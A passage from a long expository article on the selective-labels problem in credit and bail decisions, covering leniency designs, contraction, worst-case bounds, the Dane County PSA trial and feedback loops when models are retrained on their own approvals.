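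No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test with another lender's random approvals. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) proposes a related form of self-learning, but evaluates it partly by which borrowers with known outcomes the new model would replace with previously refused applicants. This can show whether the model drops bad borrowers, but not whether their replacements would repay.

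*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) comes closest to a replication, though it concerns a different correction. It returns to a study, co-written by Bücker, of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Of those accepted, 169 defaulted. The original study tried to correct for hidden reasons with a *shadow variable*, a feature that predicts default but has no separate effect on approval. It used the number of months at the applicant's current address, because this had the least effect on approval.

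Bücker reproduced the published results almost exactly, then found that time at an address barely predicted default either. It scored 0.33, where 10 is the usual minimum for a useful variable. The data therefore provide very little information about how well the bank screened its applicants. The odds of approval for a good borrower could be anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times those for a bad one, and Bücker doesn't claim the usual 95% reliability even for this range.

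Bücker also found no usable shadow variable in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014. The credit score was the best predictor of default, but it affected approval about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment. He argues that this problem is built into lending. A lender trying to predict default will use any feature that helps, so a feature it doesn't use is unlikely to predict repayment well.

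## Using differences between lenient and strict decision makers

Heckman's model needs a variable that affects approval but has no other connection with repayment, and which loan officer handles an application may be such a variable. If a bank gives each application to whichever officer is free, strict and lenient officers see similar applicants, and the lenient officers lend to some people whom the strict ones would refuse. *Leniency* here means the rate at which a decision maker approves comparable cases.

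### A second loan officer

The loan officer in the earlier example saw 1,000 applicants with identical forms, and approved 80% of the sound businesses and 20% of the troubled ones. Suppose a colleague sees another 1,000 applicants with the same form and the same mix of businesses, and approves 95% of the sound ones and 60% of the troubled ones.

| | Approved | Expected defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
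| Strict officer | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| Lenient officer | 775 | 197.5 | 25.5% |
| Difference | 275 | 107.5 | 39% |

Of the lenient officer's 275 extra loans, 39% default. The true default rate among the people the strict officer refused is 42%, but a model trained on her file would predict 18%. Comparing the two officers gives an estimate close to the true rate even though neither wrote down what she noticed.

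This method closes only part of the gap because the lenient officer also refuses 225 people. Of these, 46% would default, but the bank has no repayment data on them. An officer who approved everyone would close the gap, as the British lender did when it accepted almost every applicant.

The subtraction also assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that the lenient officer would approve everyone whom the strict officer approves. If some applicants would get a loan only from the strict officer, the 275 is the number whom only the lenient officer would approve minus the number whom only the strict officer would approve. The 39% then isn't the default rate of either group.

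### The contraction method

Lakkaraju and her co-authors used differences in leniency to compare a model with human decision makers. Their method, which *The Selective Labels Problem* calls *contraction*, only lets the model refuse people whom a decision maker approved, since theirs are the only outcomes in the record:

1. Find the decision maker with the highest approval rate, and take all of that person's cases.
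2. Rank the approved cases by the model's prediction of risk.
3. Refuse the riskiest of them until the approval rate has fallen to that of a stricter decision maker.
4. Count the failures among the cases that remain, divide by all the cases the lenient decision maker handled, and compare the result with the stricter decision maker's.

In the example, the model has to refuse 275 of the lenient officer's 775 borrowers to match the strict officer's approval rate of 50%. Suppose the bank has bought extra data on each applicant, and the 275 whom the model refuses include 118 of the 198 defaults. That leaves 80 defaults per 1,000 applicants, fewer than the strict officer's 90. If the model has only the identical forms, it can do no better than refuse 275 people at random, which leaves about 127 defaults. The strict officer then does better than the model because her impressions of the applicants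 are more informative than the forms.

The bank can't use contraction to test a model that would approve more than 77.5% of applicants, because no officer was that lenient. The estimate also uses only the most lenient officer's cases, so it will be noisy if she handled few. And it measures the model's decisions combined with hers, because all 225 of her refusals stand, even though the model might have approved some of those people and refused others.

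### Leniency as an instrumental variable

In economics, an *instrumental variable* is one that shifts a decision but has no other link to the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the decision maker's identity as an instrumental variable. The decision makers must differ in whom they approve, and their assignment to cases must be unrelated to hidden factors and outcomes, given the recorded features. They must also affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. A loan officer who phones her borrowers before each payment is due would violate this last condition.

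Let A be 1 if the lenient officer handles the case and 0 if the strict one does. As before, D = 1 means a loan and Y = 1 means a default. Chen and colleagues' formula for the default rate among all applicants with features x is

P(Y = 1 | x) = Cov(DY, A | x) / Cov(D, A | x).

With two officers, this is the extra defaults divided by the extra approvals. In the example, all the conditions for an instrument hold, but the formula again gives 39% instead of the true 30% default rate among all applicants.

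The formula fails because the extra applicants the lenient officer approves aren't typical. She approves 15 percentage points more of the sound businesses than the strict officer does, but 40 points more of the troubled ones. The formula is right only if the difference between the officers' approval rates is uncorrelated with the risk of default among applicants with the same features. If she had approved 95% of the sound businesses and 35% of the troubled ones, 15 points more of each than the strict officer, her 150 extra loans would have produced 45 defaults, and the formula would have given the correct 30%.

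Chen and colleagues prove that the formula needs this extra condition, which they consider often implausible. Without it, they calculate a range that doesn't depend on monotonicity. The lenient officer's file contains 197.5 defaults and 225 people with unknown outcomes, so the default rate among all applicants must be between 19.8% and 42.3%. The strict officer's file gives a range of 9% to 59%, which adds nothing here because it contains the lenient officer's range. With more officers, the combined range runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit, which can come from different officers' files.

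A range is sometimes enough to predict whether an applicant is more likely to default than to repay. Every value between 19.8% and 42.3% gives the same answer, because all are below 50%. Where the range includes 50%, Chen and colleagues train the model to keep its worst possible error small.

They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They invented ten loan officers, assigned them to cases at random, and hid the outcomes of the loans the officers would have refused. The officers' decisions depended partly on a hidden factor, built from the part of repayment that a model couldn't predict from the recorded features. Weighting did about as well as no correction. Training on the ranges produced more accurate models, and its advantage grew with the hidden factor's influence. It also beat the formula in a version of the test where the formula's extra condition held, perhaps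 because the ratio of two estimated covariances is unstable. Real officers might not meet the conditions that the invented officers met by design.

### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known use of leniency is a study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). It used records of 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and faced a decision about release before trial. About a quarter of the cases were set aside for a final check. The model learned from released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record. Under New York law, bail judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will return to court, so "crime" in the study's main results means a missed court date.

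Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and been reluctant to jail anyone. We can't tell which from their decisions alone, because the record doesn't contain their predictions.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, because the court schedule largely determined which judge heard a case. They divided the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer. If judges jail people in order of risk, stricter judges should first jail the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges release.

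The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an additional 6.6% of defendants compared with the most lenient fifth. Those extra jailings could all have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of them did. The rest were of defendants with lower predicted risk, including some at the low end of the scale.

The researchers then used a version of contraction. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and used the model to choose whom else to jail.

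| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra defendants jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth, judges' choices | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model, same number jailed | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| Model, same fall in missed court dates | 2.8 points | 9.9% |
| Average of the four stricter fifths, judges' choices | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Model, same number jailed | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
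| Model, same fall in missed court dates | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

Jailing more people reduces missed court dates, since people in jail can't miss them. The stricter judges reduced missed dates more than they would have by jailing extra defendants at random, but the model did much better than the judges.

The study's most quoted figures come from a more ambitious simulation in which the model decides every case. The model would cut crime by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail 41.8% fewer people with the same amount of crime. In a similar simulation with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, the figures were smaller, at 18.8% and 24.5%. Crime in that simulation included new arrests.

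These simulations release some defendants whom the judges had jailed, so nobody knows what those defendants would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues imputed the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random, an assumption that the comparison by leniency was meant to avoid. They report qualitatively similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about information that was available to judges but not to the model. Still, the figures in the table are firmer evidence, because they involve only defendants whose outcomes were recorded. The simulations also assume that judges would always follow the model, which Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim.

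### A model of the judges that beat the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They then simulated a rule that released defendants in order of how likely a judge was to release them. The rule did better than the judges by a wide margin, even though the model had no information about how a defendant behaved or looked in court. If judges used that information well, the rule should have done worse than they did.

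Their explanation is that judges are inconsistent. A model trained on many decisions learns how judges usually treat a certain kind of defendant, and it leaves out the effects of a judge's bad mood or a defendant's scruffy clothes. The factors that made judges depart from their usual practice seem to have added more noise than useful information.

If the judges' hidden reasons are mostly noise, they add little bias to a model trained on released defendants, and the imputation behind the simulations is more believable. But the result doesn't prove that judges had no useful private information. A judge who learns something useful from a defendant's answers can still do worse than the model if her inconsistency adds more error than the information removes.

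### Which judges improve on an algorithm

The algorithm in New York was hypothetical. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges already received an algorithm's risk score and recommendation, and often overrode it. They compared the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people should then have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

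The algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes. They took all defendants below a given risk score, plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of those defendants she released, and extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone. For example, the two loan officers have default rates of 18% at an approval rate of 50% and 25.5% at 77.5%. A straight line through those points reaches 31.6% at 100%, close to the true 30%. The estimate depends on the shape of the line beyond the most lenient decision maker, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several shapes, and also when they stopped at the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants.

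They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

The two groups used the recorded information in similar ways, overriding the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. When Angelova and colleagues built a model of the judges' own decisions, the less skilled judges did worse than the model, as in New York, but the skilled ones did better. This suggests the skilled judges knew something useful that wasn't in the record. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges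 were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

This is a problem for using overrides as expert training data. A system that learned equally from every override in this city would learn mostly from judges whose overrides made decisions worse. It would have to use outcomes to identify the skilled minority, because their override rates would not distinguish them from the other judges.

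### Random assignment and equal skill

All of these methods need the decision makers to receive comparable cases. Kleinberg and colleagues compared cases from the same courthouse and period and found no sign that defendants' recorded features varied with the judge's leniency, though this check can't cover unrecorded features. A bank may have more trouble than a court if it sends difficult applications to senior officers. If those officers are also stricter, their refusals will include riskier applicants than the lenient officers ever see, and the comparison will make the refused applicants look too safe.

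Differences in skill can make contraction misleading even when assignment is random. Suppose the lenient officer is better at her job, and approves all 500 sound businesses and the same 20% of troubled ones as the strict officer. She makes 600 loans, and 100 default. A model that refuses 100 of her borrowers at random leaves 500 loans with about 83 defaults, compared with the strict officer's 90. Contraction would rate the model as better than the strict officer, even though the improvement comes from the lenient officer's skill.

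Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this risk and report evidence that the most lenient judges in New York had no special ability to screen out bad defendants. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges' skill varied widely, but skilled judges were spread evenly from strict to lenient. A bank could check for the same pattern before relying on contraction, but it would need another way to measure its officers' skill.

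### The monotonicity objection

Differences in skill between judges also threaten monotonicity. If one judge assesses defendants more accurately than another, she will probably release some people the other would jail and jail some the other would release, whichever is more lenient overall. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead researchers who use leniency to estimate the effect of a decision.

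In his example, three judges each decide whether 1,000 defendants are liable for negligence. Of these defendants, 60% were negligent and 40% were diligent. Each judge makes mistakes equally often in both directions.

| | Negligent defendants found liable | Diligent defendants found liable | All defendants found liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 95% | 5% | 59% |
| Judge 2 | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Judge 3 | 55% | 45% | 51% |

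Judge 1 looks the harshest only because most defendants were negligent and he usually notices negligence. He is the least likely to find a diligent defendant liable. Suppose that being found liable raises a diligent person's chance of future negligence from 10% to 20%, and that negligent people have an 80% chance whatever the verdict. Liability then never reduces future negligence, but a researcher who compares the judges will find less of it among the defendants of judges who look harsher, and will estimate that a finding of liability reduces it by 20 percentage points.

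The same thing can happen to a bank. Suppose 60% of its applicants run sound businesses, and two officers approve sound and troubled businesses at the rates at which Judges 1 and 2 find negligent and diligent defendants liable. If each officer reviews 1,000 applicants, the more accurate one makes 590 loans with 67 defaults, and the other makes 540 loans with 102 defaults. The first officer makes 50 more loans but has 35 fewer defaults, so the subtraction gives a default rate of −70% for the extra loans. The bank would notice that a negative rate is impossible, but a milder violation could give a wrong but believable rate.

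Mungan argues that such violations are likely when evidence for and against a defendant is equally informative and judges have no strong *presumption* (the decision they would make without evidence). Judges then differ mainly in accuracy. If they have strong but differing presumptions, their leniency may vary more than their accuracy, and monotonicity becomes more plausible. He also cites research on radiologists diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays, which found that those who gave more false diagnoses also missed more real cases.

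Defenders of the method reply that it doesn't need every pair of judges to agree on a ranking, because a weaker condition, *average monotonicity*, is enough for estimating effects. This condition requires only that each person's chance of a given decision tends to rise with the judge's overall rate of making it. Defenders also have evidence from panels of judges, where several decisions on the same case are visible. In one study that Mungan describes, about 4% to 11% of cases may have violated average monotonicity, and its author calculated that this would not cause large errors.

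Mungan's example also violates the weaker condition. He points out that even a small share of violations can reverse the sign of an estimate if the decision affects the people in those cases differently enough. The panel study's results depend on the assumptions that such differences are limited and that judges vote in a panel as they would alone. Its cases came from criminal courts, where judges probably share a strong presumption of innocence, so the results may not apply to lending or medicine.

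This objection applies less to the bail studies than to the simple subtraction. Contraction counts actual failures among people whom the lenient judges released, so it doesn't require judges to rank defendants in the same way. In New York, no stricter fifth of judges released more people than a more lenient fifth in any band of predicted risk, though this is weak evidence about how the judges used unrecorded information. Angelova and colleagues designed their method to work without monotonicity, but it has to extend a trend beyond the data.

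A bank could test monotonicity on its own staff by giving the same few hundred applications to two officers who can't see each other's decisions. If the stricter officer approves many applicants the lenient one refuses, the bank shouldn't treat the difference between their files as a sample of the stricter officer's refusals.

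## Bounds, and trials that randomise the advice

A bank can work out which default rates its records rule out, even if it has no lenient officer to compare with a strict one and no loans approved at random. In the earlier example, the strict officer's file on 1,000 identical applicants showed that the default rate was between 9%, if everyone she refused would have repaid, and 59%, if they would all have defaulted. The true rate of 30% has to lie in this range because the calculation assumes nothing about why she refused anyone.

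### Worst-case bounds

For applicants with features x, the limits are

P(Y = 1, D = 1 | x) ≤ P(Y = 1 | x) ≤ P(Y = 1, D = 1 | x) + P(D = 0 | x).

The gap between them equals the refusal rate, here 50 percentage points. More records of the same kind won't narrow it, but an officer who approved 95% of applicants would leave a gap of only five points. Statisticians call these limits *worst-case bounds*. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as *partially identified* if the data are compatible with more than one value.

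*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the idea to work by Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey in 1954 on surveys that some people don't answer. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Cochran had tried worst-case bounds a year earlier and given them up as too conservative. The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of partial identification in 1989. He starts with what the data show on their own, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each narrows the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) concludes that identification isn't all or nothing, since data can be informative without determining a single number.

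Cochran's complaint still applies to many problems. Suppose a court wants to know how supervision affects attendance. Its records show each defendant's attendance either with supervision or without it, never both, so the bounds on the effect are always 100 percentage points wide and always include zero. Lending is easier because the bank needs only the outcome if it lends. The method fails for outcomes with no natural limit, such as the cost of a hospital stay.

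Even the range of 9% to 59% can settle some decisions. If the bank loses money when more than 8% of these loans default, it already knows not to lend to everyone.

### Limiting the hidden factors

The bank can narrow the range by assuming limits on how much refused applicants differ from approved ones. Rambachan and colleagues set lower and upper limits on δ(x), the default rate among refused applicants minus the rate among approved ones, and let these limits vary with the applicant's features. In the example, 18% of approved applicants default.

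| Assumption about refused applicants | Their default rate | Default rate among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 9% to 59% |
| At least as risky as approved applicants | 18% to 100% | 18% to 59% |
| At least as risky, but at most three times as risky | 18% to 54% | 18% to 36% |
| At least as risky, but at most twice as risky | 18% to 36% | 18% to 27% |
| Equally risky (missing at random) | 18% | 18% |

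The range of 18% to 27% misses the true rate of 30% because the refused applicants are actually 2.3 times as risky. The bank could not detect this mistake from its file. A narrow range is therefore reliable only if the assumption behind it is true.

The bank can also work out what default rate among refused applicants would change its decision. If it breaks even at a default rate of 25%, lending to everyone loses money once more than 32% of the refused applicants would default. Rambachan and colleagues call this threshold a "breakdown" level, and the bank has to judge whether a rate that high is plausible.

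Other data can help with that judgement. Rambachan and colleagues show how to derive limits on δ from a proxy, such as default on other credit products, or from differences in leniency. In the earlier example, the lenient officer's file limited the overall default rate to between 19.8% and 42.3%, so roughly 22% to 67% of the people the strict officer refused would default.

Many older methods limit the hidden factor's effect on the decision instead of the outcome. For example, "at most three times as risky" is equivalent to the odds of approval among people who would default being at least a third of the odds among all applicants. Rambachan and colleagues can translate such limits into their own framework, but they think it is hard to reason about how hidden factors influenced officers' past decisions. It is harder still when the final decision also depends on whether the applicant accepted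 the offer.

Credit scores built for the Australian bank under different limits differed considerably in whom they rated as low or high risk. The choice of limit could therefore change who gets a loan.

### Showing the advice at random

A bank might also want to know whether a model's advice improves its officers' decisions. It can't learn this from ordinary logs, because they don't show what an officer would have done without the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trial in which the decision-maker sees the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. A person makes every decision, so the design suits courts and hospitals that would never let an algorithm decide alone.

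An officer can make two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a loan to someone who defaults, and a *false positive* is a refusal of someone who would have repaid. The bank sees every false negative but no false positives, so it can't calculate an officer's error rate, but it can still calculate how much the advice changes that rate.

Suppose officers decide 1,000 applications without advice and 1,000 with it. Let G be the number in each group who would repay a loan.

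| Per 1,000 applicants | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and defaulted | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| Approved and repaid | 410 | 465 | +55 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | G − 410 | G − 465 | −55 |
| All errors | G − 320 | G − 380 | −60 |

G is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out of the difference in errors. If 700 of every 1,000 applicants would repay, the officers make 380 errors without advice and 320 with it. If 600 would repay, they make 280 and 220. The advice prevents 60 errors per 1,000 applicants in either case.

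The two kinds of error needn't matter equally. If a false positive costs c times as much as a false negative, the advice changes the average cost by

(change in share approved who default) − c × (change in share approved who repay).

D'Amour shows that this is the same as (1 + c) times the change in the share of applicants who are approved and then default, minus c times the change in the approval rate. A lender that already tracks approvals and defaults therefore has the data it needs, provided it randomises the advice. It still has to choose c. D'Amour points out that false negatives mostly hurt the lender, while false positives mostly hurt the applicant, so the two may disagree about the right value.

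The calculation allows officers to use any amount of unrecorded information. But it assumes that a given applicant would be equally likely to default on a loan whether or not the officer had seen the advice. It also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect the officer's decision in the next, as it could if she learned patterns in the model's advice.

### Why an algorithm acting alone can only be bounded

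Suppose the bank now wants to know how the model would do without the officer. It can calculate the model's recommendation for every past application, including those where the officer never saw the recommendation. Each application then falls into one of four groups.

| Officer | Model | Is the outcome visible? | Model's cost minus officer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Yes | 0 |
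| Refuses | Refuses | No | 0 |
| Approves | Refuses | Yes | −1 if the borrower defaults, +c if the borrower repays |
| Refuses | Approves | No | +1 if the applicant would default, −c if the applicant would repay |

Missing outcomes don't matter when the officer and the model agree, because they make the same error or none. The only uncertainty comes from people the officer refused and the model would approve. Let q be their share of all applicants. If all of them would default, they add q to the model's relative cost. If all would repay, they subtract cq. The bounds on the difference are therefore

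(1 + c) × q

wide. A model that usually agrees with the officers, or that is stricter than they are, leaves little uncertainty. A model that would greatly expand lending leaves a lot.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the bounds by combining both halves of the trial. Suppose the model would approve 600 of every 1,000 applicants. Without advice, officers approve 400 of these 600, of whom 380 repay and 20 default. With advice, they approve 450, of whom 350 repay and 100 default. The half without advice leaves 200 outcomes unknown, and the half with advice leaves 150. But both halves contain the same mix of applicants, so at least 380 of the 600 would repay and at least 100 would default. These groups can't overlap, so 120 outcomes remain unknown. At equal costs, the bounds are 24 points wide instead of 40 or 30.

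The bank can't add up the repayers from both halves, because the same kinds of people may appear in each. D'Amour notes that the combined bounds are still tighter than those from contraction, which uses only the most lenient decision maker.

### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these methods to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local rules to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The trial gave judges the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

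An earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the judges' decisions in 1,891 cases, 943 without the PSA and 948 with it.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without the PSA: signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Without the PSA: cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
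| With the PSA: signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| With the PSA: cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 24% when they had. But they set cash bail about equally often, in 25% of cases without the PSA and 26% with it. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have had the adverse outcome being measured if released on a signature bond. The PSA made no statistically significant difference to false positives, false negatives or total errors for any of the three outcomes.

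For the PSA acting alone, the uncertainty comes from the 89 people for whom judges set cash bail without having seen the PSA's recommendation against it. They are 9.4% of cases, so the simplest bounds are about 19 points wide when both kinds of error are weighted equally.

Such wide bounds can still be informative because the PSA is harsher than the judges. Suppose that a quarter of the 195 people to whom only the PSA would have given cash bail committed a new crime, the same rate as in the whole dataset. The PSA would then have set unnecessary bail for about 146 of them, or 15.5% of all cases. It could have avoided unnecessary bail for at most the 89 people to whom only the judges gave cash bail, or 9.4% of all cases. Its false positives would therefore exceed the judges' by between 6 and 15.5 percentage points, whatever those 89 people would have done. Its total errors would exceed the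 judges' by between 1 and 20 points, though a 1-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The PSA alone produced significantly more false positives than the judges for all three outcomes, but differences in false negatives were generally not significant. It also made significantly more errors in total when the outcome was a new violent crime. For any new crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judges were better only if a false positive is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. The thresholds were 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crime. Below these thresholds, neither was clearly better.

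They also searched for a rule about when to show judges the PSA. The best rule showed the PSA only for people with fairly high scores and a warning of violence, and it reduced errors by just one percentage point. The same method can evaluate an algorithm that had no part in the trial. Given the information that goes into the PSA, Llama 3, an outdated open language model, set more unnecessary bail than the judges did.

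The results seem to conflict with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges in another city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. But that study compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. In the Dane County cases where judges hadn't seen the PSA, it recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judges set cash bail 25% of the time. The PSA's poor result may therefore come partly from a harsh cutoff, and a more lenient formula based on the same scores might do better.

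### The final data, and what counts as an error

Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. The PSA shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, judges gave signature bonds to 45% with the PSA and 58% without it. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

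Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA may not predict risk well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. However, this comparison is also subject to selection bias. If judges released high-scoring people only when something else about them was reassuring, the PSA would look less accurate than it is.

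Their other explanation is that bail rarely deters anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not if the judge set bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues count setting bail as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if bail would make no difference. A tool could therefore reduce errors by their measure without preventing any crime. They acknowledge that the right decision may depend on how the person would behave both with bail and on a signature bond, but analysing both outcomes would need stronger assumptions.

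The analysis also assumes that the PSA affects behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. It leaves out other conditions that judges in Dane County can attach, such as drug tests and monitoring. If seeing a high score led judges to add monitoring to signature bonds, the same person might behave differently in the two halves of the trial, and the unknown number G would no longer cancel out. Changes in the amount of bail don't cause this problem, because the calculation uses outcomes only for people on signature bonds. A bank would need to check whether its officers respond to advice by approving the same loan at a higher interest rate.

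The trial took place in one county with one scoring system, so its results are weak evidence about other courts or better algorithms. It also can't be extended with later cases. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, which removed the comparison group. The two-year follow-up had not yet finished.

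### Whether a better algorithm exists

Regulators often want to know whether a lender could replace its algorithm with one that is at least as accurate and less discriminatory. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies this question for two groups. An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no alternative improves its fairness or its accuracy for either group without worsening another of these three measures.

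The paper measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by the difference in approval rates. Only accuracy depends on the missing outcomes, both for the current algorithm and for every alternative. The paper fills in those outcomes in every way the data allow, and each time uses the same outcomes for all the algorithms, so that refused applicants aren't assumed to be risky when judging the current algorithm and safe when judging its replacement.

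If none of these possibilities puts the current algorithm on the frontier, the paper constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a bank's new algorithm refuses every applicant of a certain type. In the past, officers approved 80% of these applicants in each group, and 10% of those loans defaulted. The default rate if all were approved must therefore be between 8% and 28% in each group. Approving them all would be wrong at most 28% of the time, compared with at least 72% for refusing them all. If such applicants are equally common in both groups, approving them also leaves the difference in approval rates unchanged, so the bank can improve its algorithm without knowing whether the applicants its officers refused would have repaid.

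The bank couldn't draw this conclusion about the 1,000 identical applicants, because their range of 9% to 59% includes 50%. The paper also provides tests for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists when outcomes are missing at random. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its software and applications to real data are under development.

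## Retraining on one's own decisions, and deliberate exploration

Most of the records so far came from decisions that people made before there was a model. Once a bank lets a model approve loans, the model's own choices determine which outcomes the bank will have when it next retrains it. (A company that trains a chatbot on reactions to the chatbot's own answers is in a similar position.)

### How a mistaken refusal survives

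Each month, the model scores new applicants and approves those above a threshold. Once the bank learns whether they repaid, it adds their loans to the training data and retrains the model, which then scores the next applicants.

Suppose the bank lends only when the predicted chance of repayment is above 60%, and its first model misjudges two kinds of business. It predicts 80% for florists, who repay 40% of the time, and 40% for food trucks, which repay 80% of the time. The bank lends to 100 florists, about 60 of them default, and the retrained model refuses florists. The bank lends to no food trucks, so it has no data to correct the other mistake. After a few rounds, it has discovered most of its mistaken approvals and none of its mistaken refusals. Its default rate has fallen, so the system appears to be working well.

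Bad luck can have the same effect as a bad model. If the bank makes five loans to each new kind of business and drops any kind with fewer than three repayments, it has a 16% chance of dropping one that repays 70% of the time, and it will never find out that it was wrong. A kind that repays only 50% of the time has an even chance of being kept, but the bank will discover that mistake from later loans.

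The threshold can also drift too high when a lender never accepts anyone below it. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) proves that, in its model, such a lender ends up overestimating the typical scores of both good and bad borrowers, because the low scorers of both kinds are missing from its data.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a new bank that needs 70% of its loans to be repaid. The bank starts with a cutoff on the FICO score, a common American credit score, then fits a model to the results and lends according to that model. When the starting cutoff was 650 or more, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. They also proved that a bank that starts with too strict a rule can't reach the best rule if retraining never makes it accept anyone the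 previous rule refused. Many common algorithms change their decisions only when they make errors on the training data, so a model that is right about everyone it accepted may never change.

An approval can hide a mistake too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a lender that approves a supposedly risky applicant at a higher interest rate. If the higher payments cause a default, retraining will reinforce the original error.

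### A population in which everyone would repay

*Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the population they predict, for example when applicants change their finances to suit a lender's rules. Earlier theory showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the population reacts mildly enough, but it assumed that every outcome is observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows that retraining on only the accepted cases can fail even if the population doesn't react at all.

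In its counterexample, everyone would repay. The single feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model predicts a repayment chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)), where θ can be anything from 0 to some limit B, and the bank approves anyone with a prediction of at least 50%. If the bank could see all outcomes, it would minimise the average error

0.9 ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(−θ)),

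which is lowest at θ = 0. The model then predicts 50% for everyone, and the bank approves them all.

If the bank starts with any θ above zero, it approves only the 10% with x = 1. They all repay, so the error on the bank's own loans is ln(1 + e^(−θ)). This falls as θ rises, so retraining raises θ to B. With B = 5, the model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for the people the bank approves and 0.7% for the rest, who would also have repaid. B can be as large as we like, so the retrained model can be arbitrarily far from the right one. The example is artificial, since the model is too simple to predict that everyone repays, but more data from the bank's own loans wouldn't help.

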